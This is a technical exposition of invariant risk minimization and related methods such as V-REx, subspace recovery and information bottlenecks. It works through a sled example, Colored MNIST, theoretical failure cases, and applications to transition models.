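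The trouble comes from the matrix inversion in the least-squares formula. The normal equations, which every least-squares solution satisfies, express the same optimality without an inversion:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$$

The squared length of the difference between the two sides is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the sled example, it is $\varepsilon^2$ in environment 1 and $4\varepsilon^2$ in environment 2. Both values fall smoothly to zero as the flag disappears.

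A network could still reduce the penalty to almost nothing without learning any invariance. Multiplying the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty by a factor of $\gamma^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors the network can learn, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the final predictor.

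How simple can the fixed predictor be? In the linear case, a single number is enough. Let $v$ be the weights that the whole model gives to the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for convex and differentiable losses, $v$ splits into a representation and a final predictor that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left side is the rate at which the error changes when all the predictions grow by a common factor. A linear model is thus invariant in IRM's sense if rescaling its predictions would not help in any environment. One can let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and take $w = 1$. Using the same derivative for any loss and any network gives the practical version, IRMv1:

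$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

The number $w$ never moves. It serves only to measure the derivative, and $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy.

Squaring a gradient from a small batch of data also squares its sampling noise, which inflates the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two independent batches, which gives the correct penalty on average. The penalty is non-convex, even for linear models, so the result can depend on the initial parameters.

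### The penalty on the sled

With squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(\Phi - V')]$. For a rule $F + kG$ it comes to

$$2\left[k^2(c^2+1) - kc\right].$$

The pooled rule has $k = 3/7$, which gives a gradient of −0.12 in environment 1 and +0.12 in environment 2. Larger predictions would therefore reduce the error in the first environment, and smaller ones would reduce it in the second. The gradients of any rule that minimises the pooled error must cancel, since otherwise rescaling its predictions would reduce that error further. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, so the pooled rule has a penalty of 0.03. For $F$ alone, the gradient is zero in both environments.

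A penalty of 0.03 is small next to the errors. The pooled rule has a total error of 0.71 and $F$ alone has 2.00, so $F$ alone has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds 43. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

However, the rule $\tfrac{2}{3}(F + G)$ also has zero penalty, because regressing $V'$ on $F + G$ gives a coefficient of 2/3 in both environments. This is a coincidence of how the larger pushes and the more responsive flag combine. The rule's total error is 1.67, which is lower than that of $F$ alone, so with only these two environments IRM would choose it however large $\lambda$ is. ICP avoids this problem because it considers subsets of the inputs and never their sums.

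A third environment is enough to eliminate the spurious rule $\tfrac{2}{3}(F+G)$. If the flag jams, so that $c = 0$, and the pushes have variance 1, the gradient for this rule is 0.44. $F$ alone is then the only linear rule, other than always predicting zero, that has no penalty in any of the three environments.

Even with enough environments, a finite $\lambda$ reduces the flag's weight without removing it. If the weight of $F$ stays at 1 and the flag's weight is small, the best flag weight in the original two environments is about $3/(7 + 20\lambda)$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why penalties differ in whether they remove a feature by expanding the loss around the point where the feature has no influence. A penalty that adds a term quadratic in the network's own weights eliminates the feature at some finite strength, while one whose leading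 term is quartic only shrinks it.

### Features, conditional means and errors

IRM requires the conditional mean of the target to stay the same. Two other families of methods are also called invariance methods, but they hold something else fixed.

The older family makes the distribution of the features the same in every environment. It comes from domain adaptation, which aims to transfer a classifier from labelled data to a new, unlabelled setting. This requirement is wrong for the sled. It would reject the push $F$, a genuine cause, because the variance of $F$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. It can also accept a spurious feature. If $c = 1$ in one environment and $c = -1$ in another, the flag reading has the same distribution in both, although its relation to the velocity is reversed.

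Matching can damage predictions as well. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two environments in which half and nine-tenths of the cases are positive. Matched features force the classifier to label the same share of cases positive in both. If that share is a half, its accuracy in the second environment cannot exceed 60 per cent, since at most half the cases can be correct positives and a tenth correct negatives. (The paper gives a ceiling of 20 per cent, which appears to be a slip.)

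The other family makes the error the same in every environment. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the errors to the loss, a method called V-REx:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e R^e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\right)$$

They derived the variance form from a worst-case objective that gives negative weight to the easier environments, to prepare the model for shifts larger than those in training. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), which applies the method to regression in mechanics, repeats their argument that the variance form is preferable because it makes the loss smoother to optimise.

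V-REx keeps $F$ when the pushes vary more, because the error of $F$ alone is the variance of the wind and does not depend on the pushes. But a gustier lake raises that error, and V-REx then rejects $F$. The three requirements differ on the sled as follows:

| Difference between environments | Same feature distribution | Same conditional mean (IRM) | Same error (V-REx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes vary more | rejects $F$ | keeps $F$ | keeps $F$ |
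| wind varies more | keeps $F$ | keeps $F$ | rejects $F$ |
| flag reversed | keeps $G$ | rejects $G$ | rejects $G$ |

The first row holds only if harder pushes don't make the sled's response more erratic. If they did, environments with harder pushes would have larger errors, and V-REx would reject $F$ there too. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows this failure for a classifier and corrects it by weighting the errors.

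V-REx has an advantage when the environments differ mainly in which inputs they contain. Tasks with different goals differ in this way because the agent visits different states. IRM is then no better than pooled training in principle, because every predictor built on the full input is already invariant, whereas V-REx makes a model of limited capacity use more of that capacity on the harder environments. But randomness in the dynamics and the policy also makes some tasks noisier than others, which favours IRM, so neither penalty is clearly the better choice for transition data.

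Both can fail on the sled when there are only two environments, though not on the same rule. The table gives the error and the IRMv1 gradient of four rules in environment 1, environment 2 and the environment with the jammed flag:

| Rule | Errors | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ alone | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Pooled: $F + \tfrac{3}{7}G$ | 0.51 / 0.20 / 1.18 | −0.12 / 0.12 / 0.37 |
| $\tfrac{2}{3}F + \tfrac{2}{3}G$ | 0.67 / 1.00 / 1.56 | 0 / 0 / 0.44 |
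| $F + \tfrac{2}{3}G$ | 0.56 / 0.56 / 1.44 | 0.44 / 1.78 / 0.89 |

Of the rules with equal errors in the first two environments, the last is the most accurate, so V-REx with a large $\beta$ would choose it. When the flag is reversed, this rule's error is 3.22, which is worse than the pooled rule's. Using both penalties together would reject both spurious rules, as would using either penalty with the jammed flag.

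### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated linear systems whose inputs included ten causes and ten effects of the target. They used three training environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5. The eight versions of the task varied whether a hidden common cause was present, whether the noise that changed was in the target or in its effects, and whether the learner received the inputs directly or after a rotation that mixed them. The rotation imitates the problem with pixels, because no single rotated input is a cause.

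IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training and ICP in all eight versions, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than pooled training's. ICP was conservative, as usual, and rarely gave weight to an effect but missed most of the causes.

The second test, Colored MNIST, became the standard demonstration. It uses handwritten digits, with label 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and label 1 for 5 to 9. The experimenters flip each label with probability 0.25, so even a perfect digit classifier is right only 75 per cent of the time. They then colour each image red or green according to the resulting label, flipping the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does. In the test environment, the probability of flipping the colour is 0.9, which reverses the relation between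 colour and label.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 comes within about six points of a model that never receives the colours. Krueger and colleagues obtained 68.7 per cent with V-REx, using the same settings. However, they note that some of the results in their table came from tuning on the test set, which is impossible when the environment is truly new. They also ran V-REx on four data sets from the DomainBed benchmark suite, tuning it only on data from the training environments. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, pooled training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52 per cent, and on each of the other three image data sets they scored within two points of one another.

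These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which restates the IRM objective, acknowledges that there was limited evidence that IRM outperformed pooled training. It attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and to how little information a single label contains. A next state with many coordinates contains more information, but each coordinate has its own mechanism, so data on one mechanism help constrain another only if the two share features.

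The penalty can still work when the environments expose the shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on fixed text features, with three kinds of planted shortcut in each of three data sets. Each shortcut differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed in the test data. IRMv1 beat pooled training by 7 to 58 percentage points in all nine cases, but did 2 to 12 points worse on data like the training data. The setting was favourable because the experimenters knew the shortcut and built the environments around it. They also cite earlier work on language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but helped more when researchers constructed environments to vary a known bias.

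### A loss for transition models

A transition model predicts a whole vector, the next state. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of a model's outputs by the same number $w = 1$. With squared error, the gradient is then the sum of the gradients for the separate coordinates, and these can cancel. If one coordinate's predictions were too small in environment 1 and another's were too large by a matching amount, the penalty there would be zero. It is safer to give each coordinate $i$ its own multiplier $w_i$ and its own penalty:

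$$\sum_e \sum_{i} \left[ R_i^e(f_i) + \lambda_i \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} R_i^e(w_i f_i)\Big|_{w_i=1} \right)^2 \right], \qquad R_i^e(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[(s'_i - f_i(s,a))^2\right]$$

The derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f_i\,(f_i - s'_i)]$, so the penalty is zero when the error in each coordinate is uncorrelated with that coordinate's prediction within each environment. Using this loss requires several choices that plain regression does not.

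The first is units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared error by $10^4$ and the penalty by $10^8$, so the same $\lambda_i$ has a very different effect. Standardising each coordinate solves this, but the scale must be the same for all environments. Dividing the sled's velocity by its own standard deviation in each environment would turn the constant coefficient of $F$ into 0.71 in one environment and 0.45 in the other, destroying the invariance the penalty is meant to find.

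Moving the origin also changes the penalty unless the average error is zero in every environment, because the effect of rescaling a position depends on where the position is measured from. Predicting the change in position, $s'_i - s_i$, removes the dependence on the origin.

The designer must also decide which coordinates should be invariant, and across which environments. As with ICP, data from a heavier sled can be used for position but not for velocity. An invariance penalty on velocity across those data would push the model to distort or discard a real cause. This is why $\lambda_i$ is indexed by coordinate, and the grouping of the data into environments may need to be as well.

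A representation shared between coordinates may have to keep a feature that is spurious for some of them. The flag's present angle is spurious for the sled's velocity but is probably a cause of the flag's next angle. The shared representation must therefore keep the angle, and only the part of the network that predicts velocity should ignore it. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and define a separate abstraction for each next-state variable. They prove that keeping only that variable's causal parents gives a model-invariant abstraction.

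With images, the next state is itself a learned representation, so a model can reach zero error and zero penalty by mapping every image to the same point. Preventing this requires a constraint on the target, such as computing it with an encoder that does not change during training. Squared error also constrains only the mean of the prediction. A planner that needs to know how uncertain a prediction is would need a separate model of the noise, perhaps a different one for each environment.

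### Published uses in models of motion

This exact loss is hard to find in published transition models, but closely related work exists. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) applies IRM to regression on drilling data, with the final multiplier absorbed into the representation as in IRMv1. Of the examples with detailed results, the closest to a transition model is the pedestrian movement predictor in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021). It predicts the next 4.8 seconds of people's paths from the previous 3.2 seconds, with recording locations as environments and no actions as input. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's error with respect to the final predictor.

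Liu and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding an input for the noise in the observations and making its value proportional to a measure of the path's curvature. The constant of proportionality was 1, 2, 4 or 8 in training and rose to 64 in the test. At 64, the average position error of pooled training was about three times its level in the training range. The penalised model's predictions changed much less, and less still with a larger $\lambda$. The gain was smaller on the unmodified recordings. At one held-out location, the penalised model's error was 0.457, against 0.536 for pooled training, but the standard deviation of 0.054 across five runs makes that advantage less certain.

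The same work shows that the penalty helps little when a real cause varies between environments. In simulated crowds, people kept a minimum distance from one another that differed between environments. When this distance was larger than any in training, the error was 0.192 for pooled training and 0.191 with the penalty. Adding a second encoder for the local style of movement reduced the error to 0.112, and combining this encoder with the penalty reduced it to 0.107. The minimum distance influences how people walk, so a model that discards it because it varies cannot predict well.

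Tomar and colleagues trained action-conditioned transition models, and their theory treats each data-collecting policy as an environment. For linear dynamics, they run ICP on each next-state variable. For neural networks, they drop the separate environments, train two models on different samples and penalise differences between the two models' patterns of similarity among predictions for a randomly chosen variable. This penalty differs from IRM's, and without environments it cannot use differences between tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it reduced prediction error most when data were scarce, and the advantage disappeared as the data grew. This suggests that the penalty suppresses accidental correlations in small samples, since errors from a hidden common cause would persist however much data the model had.

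Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, studied models that predict future image features from current features and a sequence of commands. The same command can be written as an absolute joint position or as an offset from the current position. A model trained only on absolute positions chose the correct action 53 per cent of the time, but 15 per cent when it received the same commands as offsets. Pooling both notations in training raised accuracy on offsets to 40 per cent.

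Karim and Chlon then added a penalty on the disagreement between the model's predictions for the two versions of each command. Accuracy on offsets barely changed, from 40 to 41 per cent, and accuracy on absolute positions fell from 44 to 41. But the worst-case agreement between the two predictions (where 1 means the same direction) rose from 0.78 to 0.995. Their penalty requires both versions of every input and prior knowledge that they are equivalent. IRM has a much harder problem because it has to infer the invariance from environments that share no examples.

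## When the invariance penalty finds causal features and when it fails

With only the two original sled environments, IRM selects the spurious rule $\tfrac{2}{3}(F+G)$ over $F$ alone. If someone mounts the flag the wrong way round, this rule has an error of 3.33 (for pushes of variance 1), which is worse than the 2.22 from pooled training without the invariance penalty and the 1.00 from $F$ alone. Adding a third training environment with a jammed flag prevents IRM from selecting the spurious rule.

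### How many environments a linear model needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models in which the target is a fixed linear function of some causal features, plus noise that is independent of them. The inputs are a linear mixture of the causal features and other features, which may correlate with the noise. Some linear map must be able to recover the causal features from the inputs. The guarantee does not require Gaussian data or environments that come from a particular kind of intervention.

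Suppose there are $d$ inputs and the representation keeps $r$ independent linear combinations of them. If one final predictor is optimal on this representation in every training environment, it is also optimal in all other environments that leave the target's law unchanged, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position" and number more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that an optimal final predictor's error is uncorrelated with every feature the representation keeps. In each environment, the vector of covariances between the error and the $d$ inputs must therefore lie in the $(d - r)$-dimensional space of directions that the representation discards. General position means that, for every rule except the causal one, the vectors from the different environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. They cannot all lie in the discarded space,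 so only the causal rule remains.

On the sled, the error of $\tfrac{2}{3}(F+G)$ has covariances of $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ with $F$ and $G$ in environment 1 and $(-\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$ in environment 2. Both vectors point in the same direction, which a representation that keeps only $F+G$ discards. With the jammed flag, the vector is $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$, which does not point in that direction.

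The set of all rules with zero penalty is also easy to find here. For a rule $aF + kG$, in an environment with push variance $\sigma^2$ and flag constant $c$, the penalty is zero when

$$\sigma^2(a^2 - a) + (c^2+1)k^2 - ck = 0.$$

This is an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $k$. The ellipses of the two original environments cross at four points: $(0,0)$, which always predicts zero, $(1,0)$, which is $F$ alone, and the spurious rules $(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3})$ and $(\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3})$. The ellipse for the jammed flag passes through only $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. A third environment with pushes of variance 2 and $c = 1.5$ would not rule out either spurious rule, because its ellipse passes through all four points. Such coincidences have probability zero if the environments vary at random, but they are a greater risk when one underlying cause, such as the weather, changes several things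 together.

With $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, the theorem requires more than three environments, although three well-chosen ones are enough on the sled. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments. The required number of environments grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 199 environments for a representation of rank 1, more than 100 for rank 10 and more than 52 for rank 50.

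Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing in the IRM objective controls the rank, and that for images $d$ would be the number of pixels. They analyse a classification problem in which the count depends on the number of spurious dimensions instead. A label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of hidden features follow from it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

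The causal features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The learner observes a mixture $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, from which it could in principle recover the hidden features. Let $d_e$ be the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ the number of environments. For linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM finds the best invariant predictor if $E > d_e$, under some non-degeneracy conditions. If $E \leq d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, the solution of the IRM objective must use spurious features.

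The failure comes from a direction in which the spurious features appear equally reliable in every training environment. When $E = d_e$, there is a direction $p$ such that $p^\top\mu_e$ is the same multiple of $\sigma_e^2$ in every environment, because these conditions form $d_e$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. The best classifier on $p^\top z_e$ then has the same coefficient in every training environment, so the feature satisfies IRM's invariance constraint.

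Suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and means of $(2y, 0)$ in one environment and $(0, 2y)$ in the other. A classifier that uses their sum is right 92 per cent of the time in both environments. A classifier that uses the only causal feature, which has mean $y$ and variance 1, is right 84 per cent of the time. IRM would accept the purely spurious classifier and rank it above the causal one. In a third environment with means of $(-2y, 0)$, the spurious classifier's accuracy falls to 8 per cent. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such solutions exist whenever $E \leq d_e$ and the shared direction is informative enough, and they expect both conditions to hold in high-dimensional data.

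The positive half of their result depends more on its conditions than the simple count of environments suggests. Take one causal feature $z_c$ with mean $y$ and variance 1, and one spurious feature $z_e$ with mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the first environment and mean $y$ and variance 1 in the second. There are two environments and only one spurious dimension, yet the single combined feature $z_c + 0.41 z_e$ has the same best classifier in both environments and a lower error than $z_c$ alone. Small changes to the numbers do not remove the problem. Either the non-degeneracy conditions exclude such cases, or the count is too low for representations that compress all the features into one number. The larger count of Arjovsky and colleagues, which would require four environments here, does allow for such representations.

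### Networks that are invariant only near the training data

In the linear case, each new environment removes some of the remaining spurious rules. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped the same would hold for neural networks but could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it does not always hold by constructing a network that passes the invariance test in the training environments but relies on spurious features in other environments.

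The failure can be shown with a network whose representation depends on a ball around the spurious features' typical values in each training environment. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the causal features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the final predictor weights them as pooled training would. In high dimensions, almost all of a Gaussian distribution lies at nearly the same distance from its mean, so balls of moderate size contain nearly all of the training data. With 100 spurious dimensions and balls whose squared radius is twice the typical squared distance, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The penalty is on the order of that fraction squared, so even a very large $\lambda$ hardly affects this network.

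If a new environment's spurious features are centred well away from the training ones, almost all of its data fall outside the balls, where the network is the same as the pooled solution. If the relation between spurious features and label also reverses strongly enough, the network is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. Training environments that covered the whole range of spurious features would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training would then probably do just as well.

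This existence proof shows that the objective cannot distinguish such a network from a truly invariant one. It does not show that gradient descent would find such a network, and one that switches rules at the edge of the data seems unlikely to be learned by accident. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. With a single spurious dimension, as on the sled, the bound on the share of examples outside the balls is 88 per cent, which is too loose to be useful. The result matters most for models trained on images, where spurious features have many dimensions and any two buildings or lighting set-ups may hardly overlap.

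Some later accounts omit these limits. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states that any solution of the IRM objective recovers the causal features, given "sufficient environment diversity", and cites Arjovsky and colleagues for the proof. Their theorem covers only the linear case, and no finite number of environments is known to suffice for a general network.

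### What a single derivative misses

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would reduce the error. This check is sufficient for a linear model with enough environments, but Kamath and colleagues found a simple nonlinear problem where it fails even with unlimited data and any number of environments.

Their problem is an abstract Colored MNIST with two input bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ equals the label except with probability $\alpha$, which is the same everywhere, and the colour bit $X_2$ equals the label except with probability $\beta$, which depends on the environment. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and training values of $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.2, as in the original Colored MNIST, the derivative check leads to the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues then made the digit more reliable and the colour less so, with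 $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments $(\alpha, \beta)$ of $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$. They computed the best solutions exactly and tested them on $(0.1, 0.9)$, where the colour is usually wrong. The losses are half the mean squared error:

| Method | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | Test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
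| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM, which allows only linear final predictors, relies on colour even more than pooled training does. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as $\lambda$ grows, so a heavier penalty makes the model worse.

This happens because two errors can cancel. The linear solution predicts 0.96 times the digit bit when digit and colour agree and 0.29 times the digit bit when they disagree. In the test environment, the label is equally likely to take either value when they agree, so the first prediction should be 0. When they disagree, the digit is almost always right, so the second should be 0.98 times the digit bit. The first prediction is far too large in magnitude and the second far too small, but rescaling both by a common factor to improve one would worsen the other equally. The derivative is therefore zero in the test environment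 too.

Adding environments does not help. For a fixed rule, the derivative is linear in $\beta$, so a rule that passes at two values of $\beta$ passes at all of them. The sled's spurious rule, by contrast, fails in a third environment.

All three trained rules in the table still assign the digit's label to every input, so a classifier built from any of them would be right 90 per cent of the time in the test. The harm is in the size of the predictions, which matters for a transition model because a planner uses the predicted state itself, not just its sign.

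Exact IRM avoids the problem because it requires the average label to match the prediction at every value of the prediction. Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM to identify all the representations that are invariant over the whole family, provided that the inputs and targets take finitely many values and the data distribution is an analytic function of some parameters (one with a convergent power series around every point). If the distribution is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. A flag's response to the wind could satisfy the analytic assumption if it rises smoothly with temperature, but not if it stays normal until the cloth freezes, because data from warm days would not reveal the change.

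When several predictors are invariant, exact IRM chooses the one with the lowest training error, which may not be the safest. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while another has a slightly lower loss in training but reaches nearly 0.50 elsewhere. IRM chooses the second. The difference is small, but it shows that invariant predictors can perform differently outside the training environments.

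Sampling noise is the more practical problem. Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three two-bit environments by at most 0.005, roughly as a finite sample would. After this change, predicting zero was the only rule that met the linear constraints exactly. The same would happen on the sled, where the three estimated ellipses would no longer all pass through $(1,0)$. A finite $\lambda$ tolerates small violations, so $\lambda$ should grow with the amount of data, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

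### Repairs

Avoiding the failure on the two-bit problem requires a stricter notion of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested testing the representation against a larger family of final predictors than linear ones. This would reject the bad rule in the table, since a nonlinear predictor could correct the confident and the cautious predictions separately. It would not help on the sled with two environments, where all the variables are Gaussian, so the mean of $V'$ given $F+G$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}(F+G)$ in both environments and no nonlinear predictor improves on it.

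Adding V-REx's requirement of equal errors would rule out $\tfrac{2}{3}(F+G)$. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to V-REx and similar objectives, so the method can still fail when there are fewer environments than spurious dimensions. The strictest requirement that Kamath and colleagues discuss is that the joint distribution of target and features be the same in every environment. No useful feature in the sled example could meet it, because the variance of $V'$ is 2 in one environment and 5 in the other.

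To reduce the number of environments, a method has to extract more information from each. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, do this for the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues by finding the spurious directions and removing them before fitting a predictor. Let $x = Az_c + Bz_e$. Among examples with label $+1$, the mean of $x$ is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$, so any difference between the means of two environments lies in the span of $B$. With $d_e + 1$ environments in general position, these differences reveal the whole spurious subspace. The covariances are more informative. Given the label, the covariance of $x$ is

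$$\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top,$$

and subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the causal part and leaves a multiple of $BB^\top$. Two environments are therefore enough, however many spurious dimensions there are, as long as $\sigma_e$ differs between them. The calculation is a standard matrix decomposition followed by ordinary training, so it also avoids the non-convex search that makes IRMv1 sensitive to its starting point.

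The method makes the strong assumption that, given the label, the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. The regression version requires their distribution to be the same even without conditioning on the target, and the target to have no noise. Transition data from tasks with different goals will usually violate this assumption, because the agent visits different states. In the sled example, comparing covariances would mark the push as spurious along with the flag, since the variances of both change. The method is therefore much better suited to environments that differ in appearance than to those that differ in the agent's behaviour.

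The penalty also fails when the causal features determine the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give a two-bit example in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, in which the label equals the causal bit and the spurious bit agrees with it most of the time. A linear classifier that puts some weight on the spurious bit still makes no errors, as long as the causal bit has the larger weight. Every such classifier is optimal in every environment, so the invariance condition rules none of them out, even with infinitely many environments. If the spurious feature later takes values far outside its training range, it can change the classifier's decision.

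Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a preference for representations that carry less information. The causal bit alone already gives zero error, and keeping both bits takes more information. In practice, they add the variance of the model's output, weighted by $\nu$, to the IRMv1 loss. They prove that this speeds up learning in the two-bit example. With a spurious bit that agrees 90 per cent of the time and $\nu = 0.58$, the ratio of the spurious weight to the causal weight falls below 0.001. After the same amount of time, the ratio under pooled training is still at least 0.09.

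Invariance is still needed alongside the preference for less information. If the causal information is spread over two noisy bits and a single spurious bit predicts the label better, the preference alone favors the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the two principles works in the noisy linear setting of Arjovsky and colleagues and also when the causal features determine the label. The second case requires that the causal features in new environments take no values that training did not cover. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee success. For instance, if the sled tips over above some critical push and all the training pushes are either below 2 or above 4, any threshold between 2 and 4 fits the data.

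The experimental results were less clear-cut. On a synthetic problem in which the causal features determine the label, the error rates with three environments were 0.42 for pooled training, 0.45 for IRM and 0.00 with the information term, with or without the invariance penalty. With six environments, the error rate was 0.02 with the information term alone but 0.43 with the information term and the penalty together. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help in similar cases where the combination did worse. Someone who does not know which kind of problem they have would need to get this tuning right without access to the test environment.

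In transition models, this failure affects predictions of discrete outcomes, such as whether a door opens or a gripper holds an object. A noiseless law does not cause it when the next state is continuous, because the model is then fit by regression. Without wind, $V' = F$, so ordinary regression gives the flag a weight of zero.

The variance term also fails to repair the two-environment failure on the sled. For any rule with zero penalty, the error equals the variance of $V'$ minus the variance of the prediction. Among these rules, adding $\nu$ times the prediction's variance to the error gives a loss that is lowest for the spurious rule, which has the largest variance, if $\nu < 1$, and for the constant prediction of zero if $\nu > 1$. Ahuja and colleagues' theoretical version, which minimises information subject to a cap on the average error, would choose $F$ if the cap lay between 1 and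 1.67, but setting that cap in effect requires knowing the variance of the wind.

The remaining repair is to train the features in the ordinary way and apply the invariance method afterwards, because a heavy penalty from the start may prevent a network from learning useful features. Wang and colleagues applied subspace recovery in this way to image, text and tabular data, and it improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups for networks trained with pooled training, IRM and several other methods. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), who found that retraining only the last layer on balanced data matched or beat methods that optimise the worst group directly. This suggests that ordinary networks often learn the causal features but give them too little weight. The repair helps only if the network has learned those features. Retraining on balanced data also relies on information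 about the shortcut that IRM does not assume.

### Comparisons with pooled training

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, is the best-known comparison of these methods with well-tuned ordinary training. As Kamath and colleagues summarise it, pooled training with current networks and data augmentation was already state of the art. Krueger and colleagues likewise obtained nearly identical DomainBed scores for pooled training, IRM and V-REx.

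Tuning accounts for part of the gap between these results and the first demonstrations. Kamath and colleagues report that the original Colored MNIST experiment tried many random settings for IRM and used the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while the settings for pooled training were arbitrary. When they reran the experiment with squared error and random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than pooled training. But the IRMv1 network that looked best on the training environments did notably worse in the test than always predicting zero. On their harder version, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the two methods did about equally well.

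Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses when pooled training goes wrong in the first place, using the same kind of two-bit problem. The causal bit has correlation $\gamma$ with the label everywhere, and the shortcut has an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ in training and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ in a new environment. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Li proves that the trained classifier switches to the shortcut if $\bar\rho > \gamma$. It then makes more errors than the causal rule in the new environment only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$, and the difference in error rate is

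$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

In one of Li's simulations, with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho = 0.80$, the same shortcut classifier has an error rate of 65 per cent when $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$ and 15 per cent when $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, compared with 22.5 per cent for the causal rule. If the causal bit is perfect, pooled training gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to cause an error.

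This threshold explains much of the difference between the two versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, the digit's correlation with the label is 0.5 and the colour's averages 0.7, so pooled training classifies by colour and an invariance method has a large error to correct. In the version where linear IRM fails, the correlations are 0.8 for the digit and 0.55 for the colour, so pooled training already classifies by the digit. The threshold also suggests why natural benchmarks show so little benefit, since the penalty can help much only if the shortcut is stronger than the causal signal in training and then weakens a lot. IRMv1 did win on the shortcuts that Grunenwald and colleagues planted, which reversed in the test data.

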